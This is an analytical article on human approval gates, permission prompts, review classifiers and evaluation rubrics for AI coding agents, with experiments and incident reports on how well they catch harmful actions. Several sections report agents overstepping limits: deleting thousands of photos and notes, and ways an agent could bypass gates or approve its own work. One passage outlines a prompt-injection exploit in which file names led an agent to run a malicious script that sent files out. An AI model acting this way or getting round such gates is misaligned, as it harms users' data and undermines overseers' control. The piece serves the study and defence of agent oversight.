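# Human approval gates and evaluation rubrics for AI coding agents: what they guarantee and where they fail

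## What approval gates and evaluation rubrics are

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do programming work. Given a task in ordinary language, it reads the project's files, runs commands, edits code and proposes its changes to the people responsible for the project. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot all work this way, and all can produce code faster than a person can read it. Approval gates and evaluation rubrics are two of the ways developers supervise such agents. An approval gate holds an agent's action or output until a reviewer approves it. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or a model uses to score the work.

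Approval gates are much older than AI coding agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access to something, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". Agents have made such approvals more frequent. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 agent systems they surveyed, all in commercial or public use as of April 2026, ask a person to approve individual operations while the agent works. They report that a single request to reorganize a program's login code can trigger dozens of these prompts.

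### One task, three approvals

Suppose a developer tells an agent to fix a company's invoice export, which crashes whenever a customer has no postal address. The developer may have to give approval at three points.

The earliest gate is plan approval, where the developer reviews what the agent proposes to do. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read files and run commands to explore, but in most set-ups it cannot edit the source until the developer approves a written plan. Here the plan might be to check for a missing address, leave those lines of the invoice blank and add a test. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer uses the same keystroke to approve the plan and to choose between approving each later edit by hand and switching to "auto mode", where a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the developer. Choosing auto mode can therefore remove most of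 the later requests for approval.

The next kind of gate, the permission prompt, applies to a single action. For example, an agent may need to run the tests, find a library missing and issue a command to download it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the developer has to approve most commands, file edits and network requests one at a time. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers in Codex: a sandbox, which limits what the agent's commands can access, and an approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask for approval. With the usual settings, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but it asks the developer before downloading the library because the download needs network access.

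Finally, the agent opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that others review before anyone merges it into the shared code. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains how a project can block merges into its main branch until a set number of reviewers have approved. An approval counts toward that number whether the reviewer wrote at least one comment (a substantive review) or nothing (a silent approval). GitHub also holds back the automated workflows that would build and test an agent's changes until a person clicks a button, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. This delays the test results, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove the requirement.

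The reviewer sees something different at each gate. A plan describes what the agent intends to do but contains no code yet. A command is only one step, and its danger may depend on the context. The pull request contains the whole change, but by then the agent has already run its commands on somebody's machine.

Few teams send every action to a person. In the usual arrangement, described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), rules block some actions and allow others, and a person decides on the rest. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a variant in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation. Passing a decision from an automatic check to a person is called escalation. Coverage is the share of actions or changes that reach a given reviewer.

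### What an approval can provide

People expect three separate things from an approval but often conflate them. Enforcement means nothing proceeds without approval. Detection means the reviewer notices what is wrong. Accountability means there is a record of who approved what.

Accountability is the easiest to get. Codex can log every approval or denial and whether the decision came from the user or a configuration file, but this logging is off by default. OpenAI uses such logs internally to investigate security alerts about odd behavior on a machine. Investigators can look up the original request, the agent's actions and the approvals. The log can show that a developer approved the download at 3:14 in the afternoon, but not whether the developer read the command first.

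A gate can likewise enforce approval without detecting harm. Suppose an agent issues 100 commands, three of them harmful, and a permission prompt appears before each one. The developer, busy with something else, approves all 100. Enforcement is perfect because no command ran without approval, but none of the harmful commands was detected. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, find that the major agent platforms are converging on a design in which the agent pauses, presents structured information and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. They also cite warnings from Anthropic and Perplexity that people who get used to such prompts start to approve without scrutiny.

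Wang and colleagues rate approval during a run as a strong security guarantee because every sensitive action needs explicit consent, yet on the same page they call its users "OK-button machines". Both descriptions can be right if the guarantee covers only consent. Turan (2026) argues similarly in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that software frameworks already provide a way to pause, and that the hard part of the engineering is deciding what to stop.

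### When enforcement holds

Even the narrower guarantee has conditions.

Every route to the effect has to pass through the gate. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle complete mediation, meaning that the system must check every access to every object for authority. It is easy to break by accident. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent push directly to the main branch of the repository it is working in, so the invoice fix could reach the shared code without a pull request unless the team sets up branch protection on GitHub. By default, branch protection rules do not bind administrators, and presumably they would not bind an agent that pushes with an administrator's credentials either. Anthropic also warns that rules matching the text of a command can miss commands that the agent runs from inside a program.

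Turan calls the missing property "interception completeness" and ranks designs by how close they come to it. In the weakest designs, the agent is configured to ask for approval, and safety depends on its doing so. Only the strongest designs rule out a bypass, because the agent has no direct access to files, the network or deployment, and every request goes through the guard.

The change that takes effect has to be the one the reviewer approved. GitHub records the exact set of changes at the moment of approval and, if a project turns the option on, cancels the approval when that set later changes. The Open Source Security Foundation's guidance *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* describes the attack this prevents, in which someone gets a harmless change approved and then adds dangerous code just before the merge. A project can instead require approval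 of the latest push from someone other than the person who made it. Plan approval meets this condition least well, because the developer approves a paragraph of prose and the edits that follow may not match it.

The agent must also be unable to approve its own work. By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks an agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. It also blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own terminal window, which would let it operate the interface meant for the user. A developer could also have an agent write code and then approve it as if it were a colleague's. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work toward the required number, according to *Review output from Copilot*.

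Some approval gates let another model give the approval. OpenAI offers a separate reviewing agent for Codex because the working agent has been optimized to finish the task and may therefore treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September 2026 that an approval from Copilot's reviewer can count toward the number a project requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can enable it and restrict it to certain files. SLSA's *Source* requirements, part of a security standard for the software supply chain, are stricter. At Level 4, two trusted persons must review every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organization has authorized, so Copilot's approval could not replace either person's review.

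### Rubrics, tests and thresholds

A rubric breaks the question "is this change any good?" into smaller ones. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, give each criterion a weight: 1 for nice to have, 2 for important, 3 for essential. A judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether each criterion is met, marks it 1 or 0. The rubric score is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met:

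score = (sum of weight × mark) ÷ (sum of weights)

For the invoice bug, a four-line rubric might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's mark |
|---|---|---|
| An invoice for a customer with no address exports, with the address lines blank | 3 | 1 |
| The fix also covers the spreadsheet export, which has the same fault | 2 | 0 |
| The change deletes or weakens no existing test | 3 | 1 |
| The change touches only the invoice code | 1 | 1 |

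The score is (3 + 3 + 1) ÷ 9, or about 0.78. It doesn't show which criterion failed, and this problem is more serious in a longer rubric. If a rubric has nineteen criteria of weight 2 and one essential criterion of weight 3, a change that fails only the essential criterion still scores 38 ÷ 41, or about 0.93.

A test, unlike a rubric, runs the code. A test for the first line of the table would create a customer with no address, call the export and fail if the program crashed. A judge using a rubric reads the change instead, and may be wrong about what the code does when it runs. But a rubric can cover things that tests seldom check, such as whether the agent rewrote files it should have left alone, and it doesn't require a working copy of the program.

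A rubric doesn't stop anything by itself either. Raghavendra and colleagues mainly use the score to pick the best of sixteen attempts at the same problem, so one attempt is always chosen, even if all of them are poor. To compare rubrics with tests, they needed a yes-or-no result, so they counted a score of 0.7 or more as acceptance. A rubric becomes a gate when a threshold like that determines whether a change can be merged. The invoice fix passes at a threshold of 0.7 and fails at 0.8. Similarly, Copilot's reviewer gives an opinion, not a score, on whether each pull request is ready, and that opinion doesn't affect whether the pull request can be merged until an administrator lets it count as an approval.

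A rubric used as a gate must meet the same conditions for enforcement as any other gate. On GitHub, a project can implement it as a required status check, an automated result that must be favorable before a merge. Unless the project names the one application allowed to report that result, any person or program with write access can set it, possibly including the agent whose work is under review.

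### Counting what gets through

A short formula helps in comparing gates. Let N be the number of items (commands or pull requests), p the share of them that are harmful, c the coverage, and d the detection rate, the share of bad items reaching the reviewer that the reviewer stops. Then

harmful items that pass = N × p × (1 − c × d)

If 10 of 10,000 items are harmful and coverage is 0.75, the reviewer sees 7.5 of the harmful items on average. With a detection rate of 0.5, the reviewer stops 3.75 of those and approves the other 3.75. Adding the 2.5 that the reviewer never saw, 6.25 harmful items pass. Perfect detection would still let the 2.5 unseen items through, and a developer who sees every item but always presses yes lets through all ten.

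Now let the agents produce twice as much.

| Case | N | d | Harmful | Stopped | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Volume doubles, detection holds | 20,000 | 0.5 | 20 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Volume doubles, detection halves | 20,000 | 0.25 | 20 | 3.75 | 16.25 |

In the last row, the reviewer stops the same number of harmful items as before, and all ten additional ones get through. This is plausible because review capacity, the number of items a reviewer can examine in a given time at a stated level of care, is limited. At one minute each, the original 7,500 reviews take 125 hours. If the volume doubles but the hours stay the same, each item gets thirty seconds, and detection would probably fall, though not necessarily by exactly half.

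The formula doesn't account for good work that the reviewer wrongly stops. If the reviewer in the starting case also rejects 5% of acceptable items (the false-positive rate), there are about 375 needless stops and 3.75 useful ones, a ratio of 100 to 1. The formula also assumes that coverage is the same for harmful and harmless items. Where rules send the riskier actions to a person, c should be the share of harmful items that reach the reviewer, which may be well above the share of all items that do. The hardest value to guess without data is d, which an experiment with 1,053 people approving an agent's commands was designed to measure.

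## An experiment on 1,053 people approving an agent's commands

Anthropic published the experiment on 7 August 2026 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The article announced that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In auto mode, a reviewing model, called a classifier, replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic cites the experiment as evidence that the typical user is safer with the classifier than with their own approvals.

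Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands.

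The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The margin of error for the testers' rate is about two percentage points. The detection rates of 0.5 and 0.25 used as examples earlier are both higher than the rate these testers achieved. Out of ten harmful commands, reviewers like these would let through between eight and nine on average, and the classifier would let through about one.

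### Where people and the classifier overlapped

Testers approved 800 commands that the classifier blocked and refused 6 that it allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the tester and the classifier let it through, the two together would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the judgment of more than a thousand testers to the classifier would have raised detection only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

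The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If they had done as well on these as they did overall, they would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder than average for people too, so a second reviewer may catch fewer of the first one's misses than its overall performance would suggest.

The testers weren't working behind a classifier, though, and someone who sees only the few actions that a model has flagged as doubtful might read them more closely. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a related experiment. Its 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action let through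 40.3% of this overreach. For another group, a model first cleared eight harmless actions, leaving ten prompts that included all seven cases of overreach, and this group let through 46.1%. Removing the routine prompts therefore brought no visible gain, although a session of about eleven minutes may be too short for people to tire of prompts.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic attributes the testers' decline to fatigue.

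But each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report randomly assigning testers to see it early or late, or fixing the length of their sessions. Testers who click through prompts without reading them probably reach the fiftieth sooner, so the late group may contain more of them. The rate could then fall even if no tester became less attentive. Still, some of the decline probably comes from people paying less attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 33.6% of 107 software practitioners said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) describes a similar drift among people who review agents' pull requests.

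### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic presents the experiment alongside usage data from Claude Code, where users approve 97% of permission prompts. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported a figure of 93%. Anthropic sees such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

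That concession matters because, when harmful commands are rare, the approval rate barely reflects whether users catch them. If one command in a thousand is harmful, and two users refuse harmless commands equally often, their approval rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points even if one catches every harmful command and the other catches none. A 97% approval rate is consistent with either user. People may have refused the other 3% of commands for good reason, or because they changed their minds about which library to install. The rise from 93% could mean that users grew careless or that the agent got better at proposing commands they want.

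A planted command avoids this problem because the experimenter knows the right answer in advance. The share of people who refuse it is the detection rate, however common harmful commands are in ordinary work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends much the same check for financial firms that rely on human approval. The firm inserts proposals that are wrong but harmless, blocks them before they take effect, and counts how many the reviewers notice. A software company could run this test with its own developers on its own code, which would answer several of the objections to Anthropic's version.

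Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the experiment, which makes the detection rate hard to interpret, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. For the testers, the nearest substitute is the 3% of prompts that ordinary users refuse. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, they were four to five times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. After 50 prompts, refusals of the dangerous command fell to 5%, and that difference nearly disappeared.

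Developers describe their own behavior more favorably. Of the practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action. The share who said they often approve an action without close review ranged from 21% for access to secrets to 36% for access to the internet, but 64% said they do so for at least one type. The last figure is more worrying because one careless approval can be enough for an agent to do damage.

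### Why developers reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for permission prompts. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people review plans more carefully.

There are good reasons why they might. A developer may see one plan for a task that later produces dozens of prompts. The developer can compare a plan with what they had in mind, whereas judging a shell command takes some technical knowledge. Refusing a command halfway through a task also holds up the work more than refusing a plan does.

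But developers may reject a plan that isn't dangerous. For the invoice bug described earlier, the agent might propose to rewrite the whole export module when a three-line check would do, and the developer would reject the plan even though it was safe. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, the most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or was changing more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers can spot misunderstandings and overcomplicated approaches in a plan, so we would expect a high rejection rate if they use plan approval to steer the work. They also decide when to ask for a plan, presumably for larger or vaguer tasks, where the agent's first proposal is less likely to be what they want.

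The 39% doesn't measure how often people detect harm, because nobody planted a dangerous plan to see who would notice. Refused commands are also hard to classify, because a developer may be objecting to that one step or to the direction the agent has taken. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users say which they mean.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to take the same care with its commands. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Deleting a folder or reading a password file may leave no trace in the finished code, so a developer who relies on reading the code can miss it.

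### Commands that raise no prompt

The approval rate covers only the prompts that appear, and many Claude Code users have reduced their prompts by writing allow-rules, which let Claude Code run certain kinds of commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

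Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic writes that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can also delete files or send them elsewhere. It isn't clear whether the percentages refer to all active users or only to those who have written a rule. The share of all active users with a rule that lets practically anything through is almost half in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

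Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point either turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts off. In the earlier formula, these habits reduce coverage, while inattention reduces detection. If harmful commands were as common in the sessions without prompts as in the rest, coverage could be no higher than 0.75. With a detection rate of 0.136, permission prompts would then stop at most about one harmful command in ten, before accounting for any of the broad rules.

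A third group in Yan's experiment wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They were much more cautious than Claude Code's users appear to be, choosing "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. But they then approved two thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under a rule. The rules kept coverage fairly high, but this did little good because people usually approved the overreach when asked.

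### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyze their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 is a reversible change on the user's own machine, 7 is damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. The agent did harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

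These are real projects with real consequences, which the experiment lacked. As a comparison of the two modes, though, this is much weaker evidence.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode or what triggers a flag. The published gap could therefore appear even if both modes were equally safe. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in six, all of them flagged. If the pipeline flagged 95 manual sessions in total, the rate would be 6.3%. If it flagged 250 auto mode sessions, perhaps because attempts that the classifier blocked also look suspicious, the rate would be 2.4%. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

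Users had also chosen their mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Random assignment would have prevented two possible biases. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. Anyone who followed that advice would have used manual approval where severe harm was possible, which could make manual approval look worse than it is. But people who keep manual approval on may be more careful than average, which would make it look better than it is.

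The grades also come from a model, and Anthropic doesn't report checking them against human judgments. Severity may be fairly easy to grade when a database has lost its rows. Whether a user "explicitly" asked for an action is harder to judge, particularly in a manual session, where the user may have approved the command that did the damage.

### How far the main result carries

Every tester encountered a planted command and the vendor recorded every decision, so flagging isn't a problem in this experiment. The main doubt is whether developers at work would behave like the testers.

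The testers were working on strangers' code in a temporary environment, so they had nothing of their own to lose, and a person who noticed the command may have approved it because nothing there was worth protecting. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 82.2% said they are more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Some of the 910 approvals could therefore have come from people who read the command and correctly judged that it could do no harm. Anthropic reports no follow-up interviews that would show how many did.

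Other features of the study would push the figure up. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while real ones can look harmless. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks permission to send a report to the auditor. The recipient and file name are both fine, but several steps earlier the agent copied the raw invoices into that file, and even a reviewer who reads the prompt carefully can't tell that from it.

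Nobody appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment. The closest independent studies are the one by Yan and another by Hossain and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The volunteers saw one of four versions of the prompt, ranging from a short description of the action to a version that restated the user's original instruction and explained what the action would lead to, given the earlier steps.

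| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad items per person | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, every action approved by hand | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with consequences | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

People did far better in both of these studies than in Anthropic's. One likely reason is that bad requests were common in them, whereas Anthropic's testers met only one among many routine prompts, and research on vigilance has long found that people miss rare targets more often. Anthropic's design is closer to ordinary work with an agent in this respect. The studies also differed in their tasks, since neither independent study involved programming, and in what they counted as bad. In Yan's study, 30 of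 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Without that item, people stopped about 68% of the overreach. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to Anthropic's and had a more similar result. In that study, 303 people carried out realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed.

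Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product that includes the classifier and used these results to justify making the classifier the default. The outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, but that doesn't rule out a choice of commands that favored the classifier. Anthropic describes the commands only as clearly dangerous and doesn't state how many different ones there were. If there were only a few, the classifier's 89% rests on much less evidence than 1,053 trials suggest. It is also unclear how much programming experience the testers had. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart caption.

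Independent commentary has been fairly favorable to the main finding. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behavior and that auto mode is the better choice, but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through. Willison also asks for more independent confirmation of a different claim in the same article, about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

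The classifier would probably still catch more commands of this kind than people reviewing their own code. To match it, people would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did, and working on their own code seems unlikely to make that much difference. The 13.6% figure is much less reliable as an estimate for other developers, tools or prompts. Hossain and colleagues found that the content of the prompt matters a good deal. People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with the plain version and 24.2% with the fullest one. Most of that improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging the same facts around their consequences brought a further gain, but with 20 people in each group, it was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

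Better prompts also have drawbacks. Volunteers who saw the fullest version approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests (85.8% against 91.7%), and their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16. At a hundred prompts a day, that is 55 minutes of reading instead of 27. The volunteers judged only twelve requests, so it is unclear whether a developer would still spend 33 seconds on the hundredth.

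## What 290 reports of agents mishandling files show about approval prompts

Approving a dangerous command in an experiment like Anthropic's causes no real loss, but users' complaints describe real losses, and some include what the user had approved beforehand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their file access. "YOLO mode" is a common name for running an agent with its permission prompts switched off.

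Of the 290 reports, 205 are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 agent programs, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, where someone demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

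To identify the causes, the researchers labeled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labeled all 290, and the researchers checked its labels and refined their definitions as they went. They don't report how often the agent's labels matched theirs.

One report can have several causes. Of the 290 reports, the model's behavior contributed to 168, the program that runs the model's commands and shows the prompts contributed to 218, and user review contributed to 105. Those 105 include 80 with automatic approval and 31 with prompts that told the user too little, so six must have both problems.

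"User review" is a slightly misleading name for the larger group, because nobody reviews an automatically approved action when it happens. An uninformative prompt lowers detection, but automatic approval lowers coverage, which better prompts would not fix. In *Cursor tried to wipe my computer*, for example, a user describes a clean-up command that named the home directory as a second folder to delete. The mistake was visible in the command, but Cursor was on auto-run.

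These counts are not failure rates. People post when an agent has wiped a drive, but seldom when a prompt has stopped one from doing it. The collection has at least one report of a prompt working. A user asked Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting the entire folder, and the permission prompt prevented the deletion. Nobody knows how many such cases went unreported, or how many sessions ended without trouble.

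Without that denominator, comparisons can mislead. About 28% of the reports involve automatic approval, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that Anthropic says start with prompts off. That similarity does not show that prompts make no difference, because the reports cover many other programs, some describe flaws that never hurt anyone, and people who switched off their prompts may be less willing to complain in public. Reporters may also leave out that they approved an action themselves. One user admitted to repeatedly approving the deletion of configuration files without reading the prompts, but someone who blames the tool has little reason to volunteer that.

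### Why a short command can tell the user so little

A permission prompt usually shows a command, but the harm comes from what the command does to files. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code setup.py contains. The example comes from a demonstrated attack on Copilot, in which file names containing hidden instructions led the agent to run a malicious setup.py that sent system files to the attacker's server. The user would have had to open and understand the script to discover this, however carefully they read the prompt.

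The same thing can happen without an attacker. In *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, a Cursor user describes a release-packaging script that the agent had written in an earlier session. By default, the script emptied its output folder before copying files in, and the default output folder was the user's collection of notes. A request to run a packaging script would not have revealed either default.

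Long commands can be hard to review, which is a different problem. When the researchers asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a small program that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the result. The prompt can also hide part of the command. A Codex user reported in *Approval only showing start of command* that the prompt showed only the part before "&&", which joins two commands, but approving it let both run.

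An incident outside the collection shows how much the eventual loss can differ from what the user approved. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general computer work, to organize his wife's desktop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, the job included deleting temporary Office files. Davidov approved deleting these files, which, as described, hardly anyone would miss.

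The agent then used a script to reorganize some photos. In a message quoted by Futurism, it told Davidov that the script had deleted "what it thought was a separate empty folder" but was really the existing photos folder. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the loss at more than 15,000 photos, taken over 15 years. Because the agent had deleted them through the terminal, they weren't in the Trash, and Davidov got them back only with help from Apple support and an iCloud recovery feature.

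To prevent the loss, Davidov would have needed to see the folder's full path and file count before the script deleted anything. The command alone might not have been enough, since a path means little to someone who doesn't know where the agent has put things. An explanation from the agent could have been worse, because it would presumably have described the folder as empty. The file count has to come from the file system, which records what each folder contains.

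One report in the collection describes a similar mistake. Cowork copied 110 legal documents stored in iCloud and then deleted the originals, but the copies were empty placeholders. The commands would again have looked reasonable, since copying came before deleting, and a list of file sizes would have exposed the problem.

### Showing effects and undoing them

Zhong and colleagues propose checking what happens to files instead of what commands look like. Their system, YoloFS, is a layer of Linux software between the agent and the disk. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change and leaves the original alone, but the agent sees the project as if the change had gone through. At the end of the session, the user gets a list of the files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to apply the changes or discard them. The agent can't apply them itself.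 After each command, the agent gets a list of that command's effects and can go back to an earlier snapshot.

Undoing changes doesn't help once an agent has read a password and sent it to someone. Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the 207 incidents and exploits in the collection. When a program tries to open a file that the user hasn't yet made a decision about, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user. If a malicious library tries to read the user's private login key while the agent is building a project, the prompt names the key file, whereas an ordinary permission prompt would show only the build command. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access.

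Many existing protections don't cover shell commands. A reply to a Cursor user in *Critical incident* explains that the product's protection for files outside the project limits its editing tools but not terminal commands. Undo features can also fail to reverse changes made by shell commands. In *Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's coding agent reports that a faulty command emptied many of about 54 files and that the built-in undo didn't restore them.

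The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command had a destructive side effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. One of these was a deployment script that copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Even then, nothing was lost, because the changes were still waiting for the user's decision.

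Codex, without YoloFS, asked for approval in all 11 projects because its sandbox had blocked the command. The researchers didn't count this as success, since the prompt showed the command and not the side effect. That seems fair, but they were more generous to their own system in the three cases that Claude Code accepted. Those end well only if the user spots the problem in the final list, which makes the final review another approval gate. No people took part in the test, so we don't know how often users would spot the problem. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing folder would stand out, but after a long session on a large project the list could contain hundreds of files.

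A second test used 112 simple file operations, with a program clicking "allow" on every prompt.

| | Claude Code alone | Claude Code with YoloFS |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 98% | 99% |
| Prompts per task, all tasks | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Prompts per task, files inside the project | 0.8 | 0 |
| Prompts per task, files outside the project | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Most of the reduction came from work inside the project, where YoloFS lets the agent make changes freely and leaves the checking until the end. The count of prompts doesn't include that final check, so YoloFS saves the user less time than the table suggests. YoloFS also covers only files, so it can't restore rows that a command deletes from a remote database.

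### How practitioners decide what to allow

Better information helps only if people use it. Salerno and colleagues studied how software practitioners make these decisions. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then turned the recurring answers into a survey. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 answered the questions about permissions. The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online communities, and people with strong views about permissions may have been more likely to take part. The participants also described their own behavior, which the researchers didn't observe.

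Many survey respondents judge a request by whether it fits the task. 67.3% said they are less likely to grant a request that doesn't, and 63.6% said they check unexpected requests more carefully. This is a sensible way to catch an agent that has strayed from its task, but it doesn't work well against hidden effects. Running setup.py fits the task of setting up a project, and running a code formatter fits the task of tidying code, even if the formatter also deletes files.

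They also consider whether they could undo the action. One interviewee relies on backups and version control to recover from mistakes, and prefers to carry out any justified deletion personally. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be reversed and how. But a backup may lack data the user assumes it contains. The Cursor user who lost the notes had a copy of the project on GitHub, but that copy didn't include the personal data.

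Fatigue and time pressure make people review less carefully. One interviewee had been quite concerned about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring". Another described working to a three-hour deadline by letting the agent generate the code, testing that it worked and shipping it without reading any of it. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Yet 57.9% wanted permanent logs of what the agent had done, so people may want more information to be available without intending to read most of it.

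Some of the fatigue comes from prompts that should never have appeared. Several reports collected by Zhong and colleagues describe Codex asking again after the user had chosen "Allow every time". In another, users counted 20 to 30 prompts per task even though they had given the agent full access. Fixing these faults would reduce the burden on users without reducing safety.

The practitioners' accounts also cast doubt on systems that use past approvals to learn which requests to grant automatically. Someone who has clicked "allow" a hundred times may trust the agent or may have been in a hurry. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval alone shouldn't count as evidence that the user wants the system to make the same decision in future.

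### What a refusal rules out

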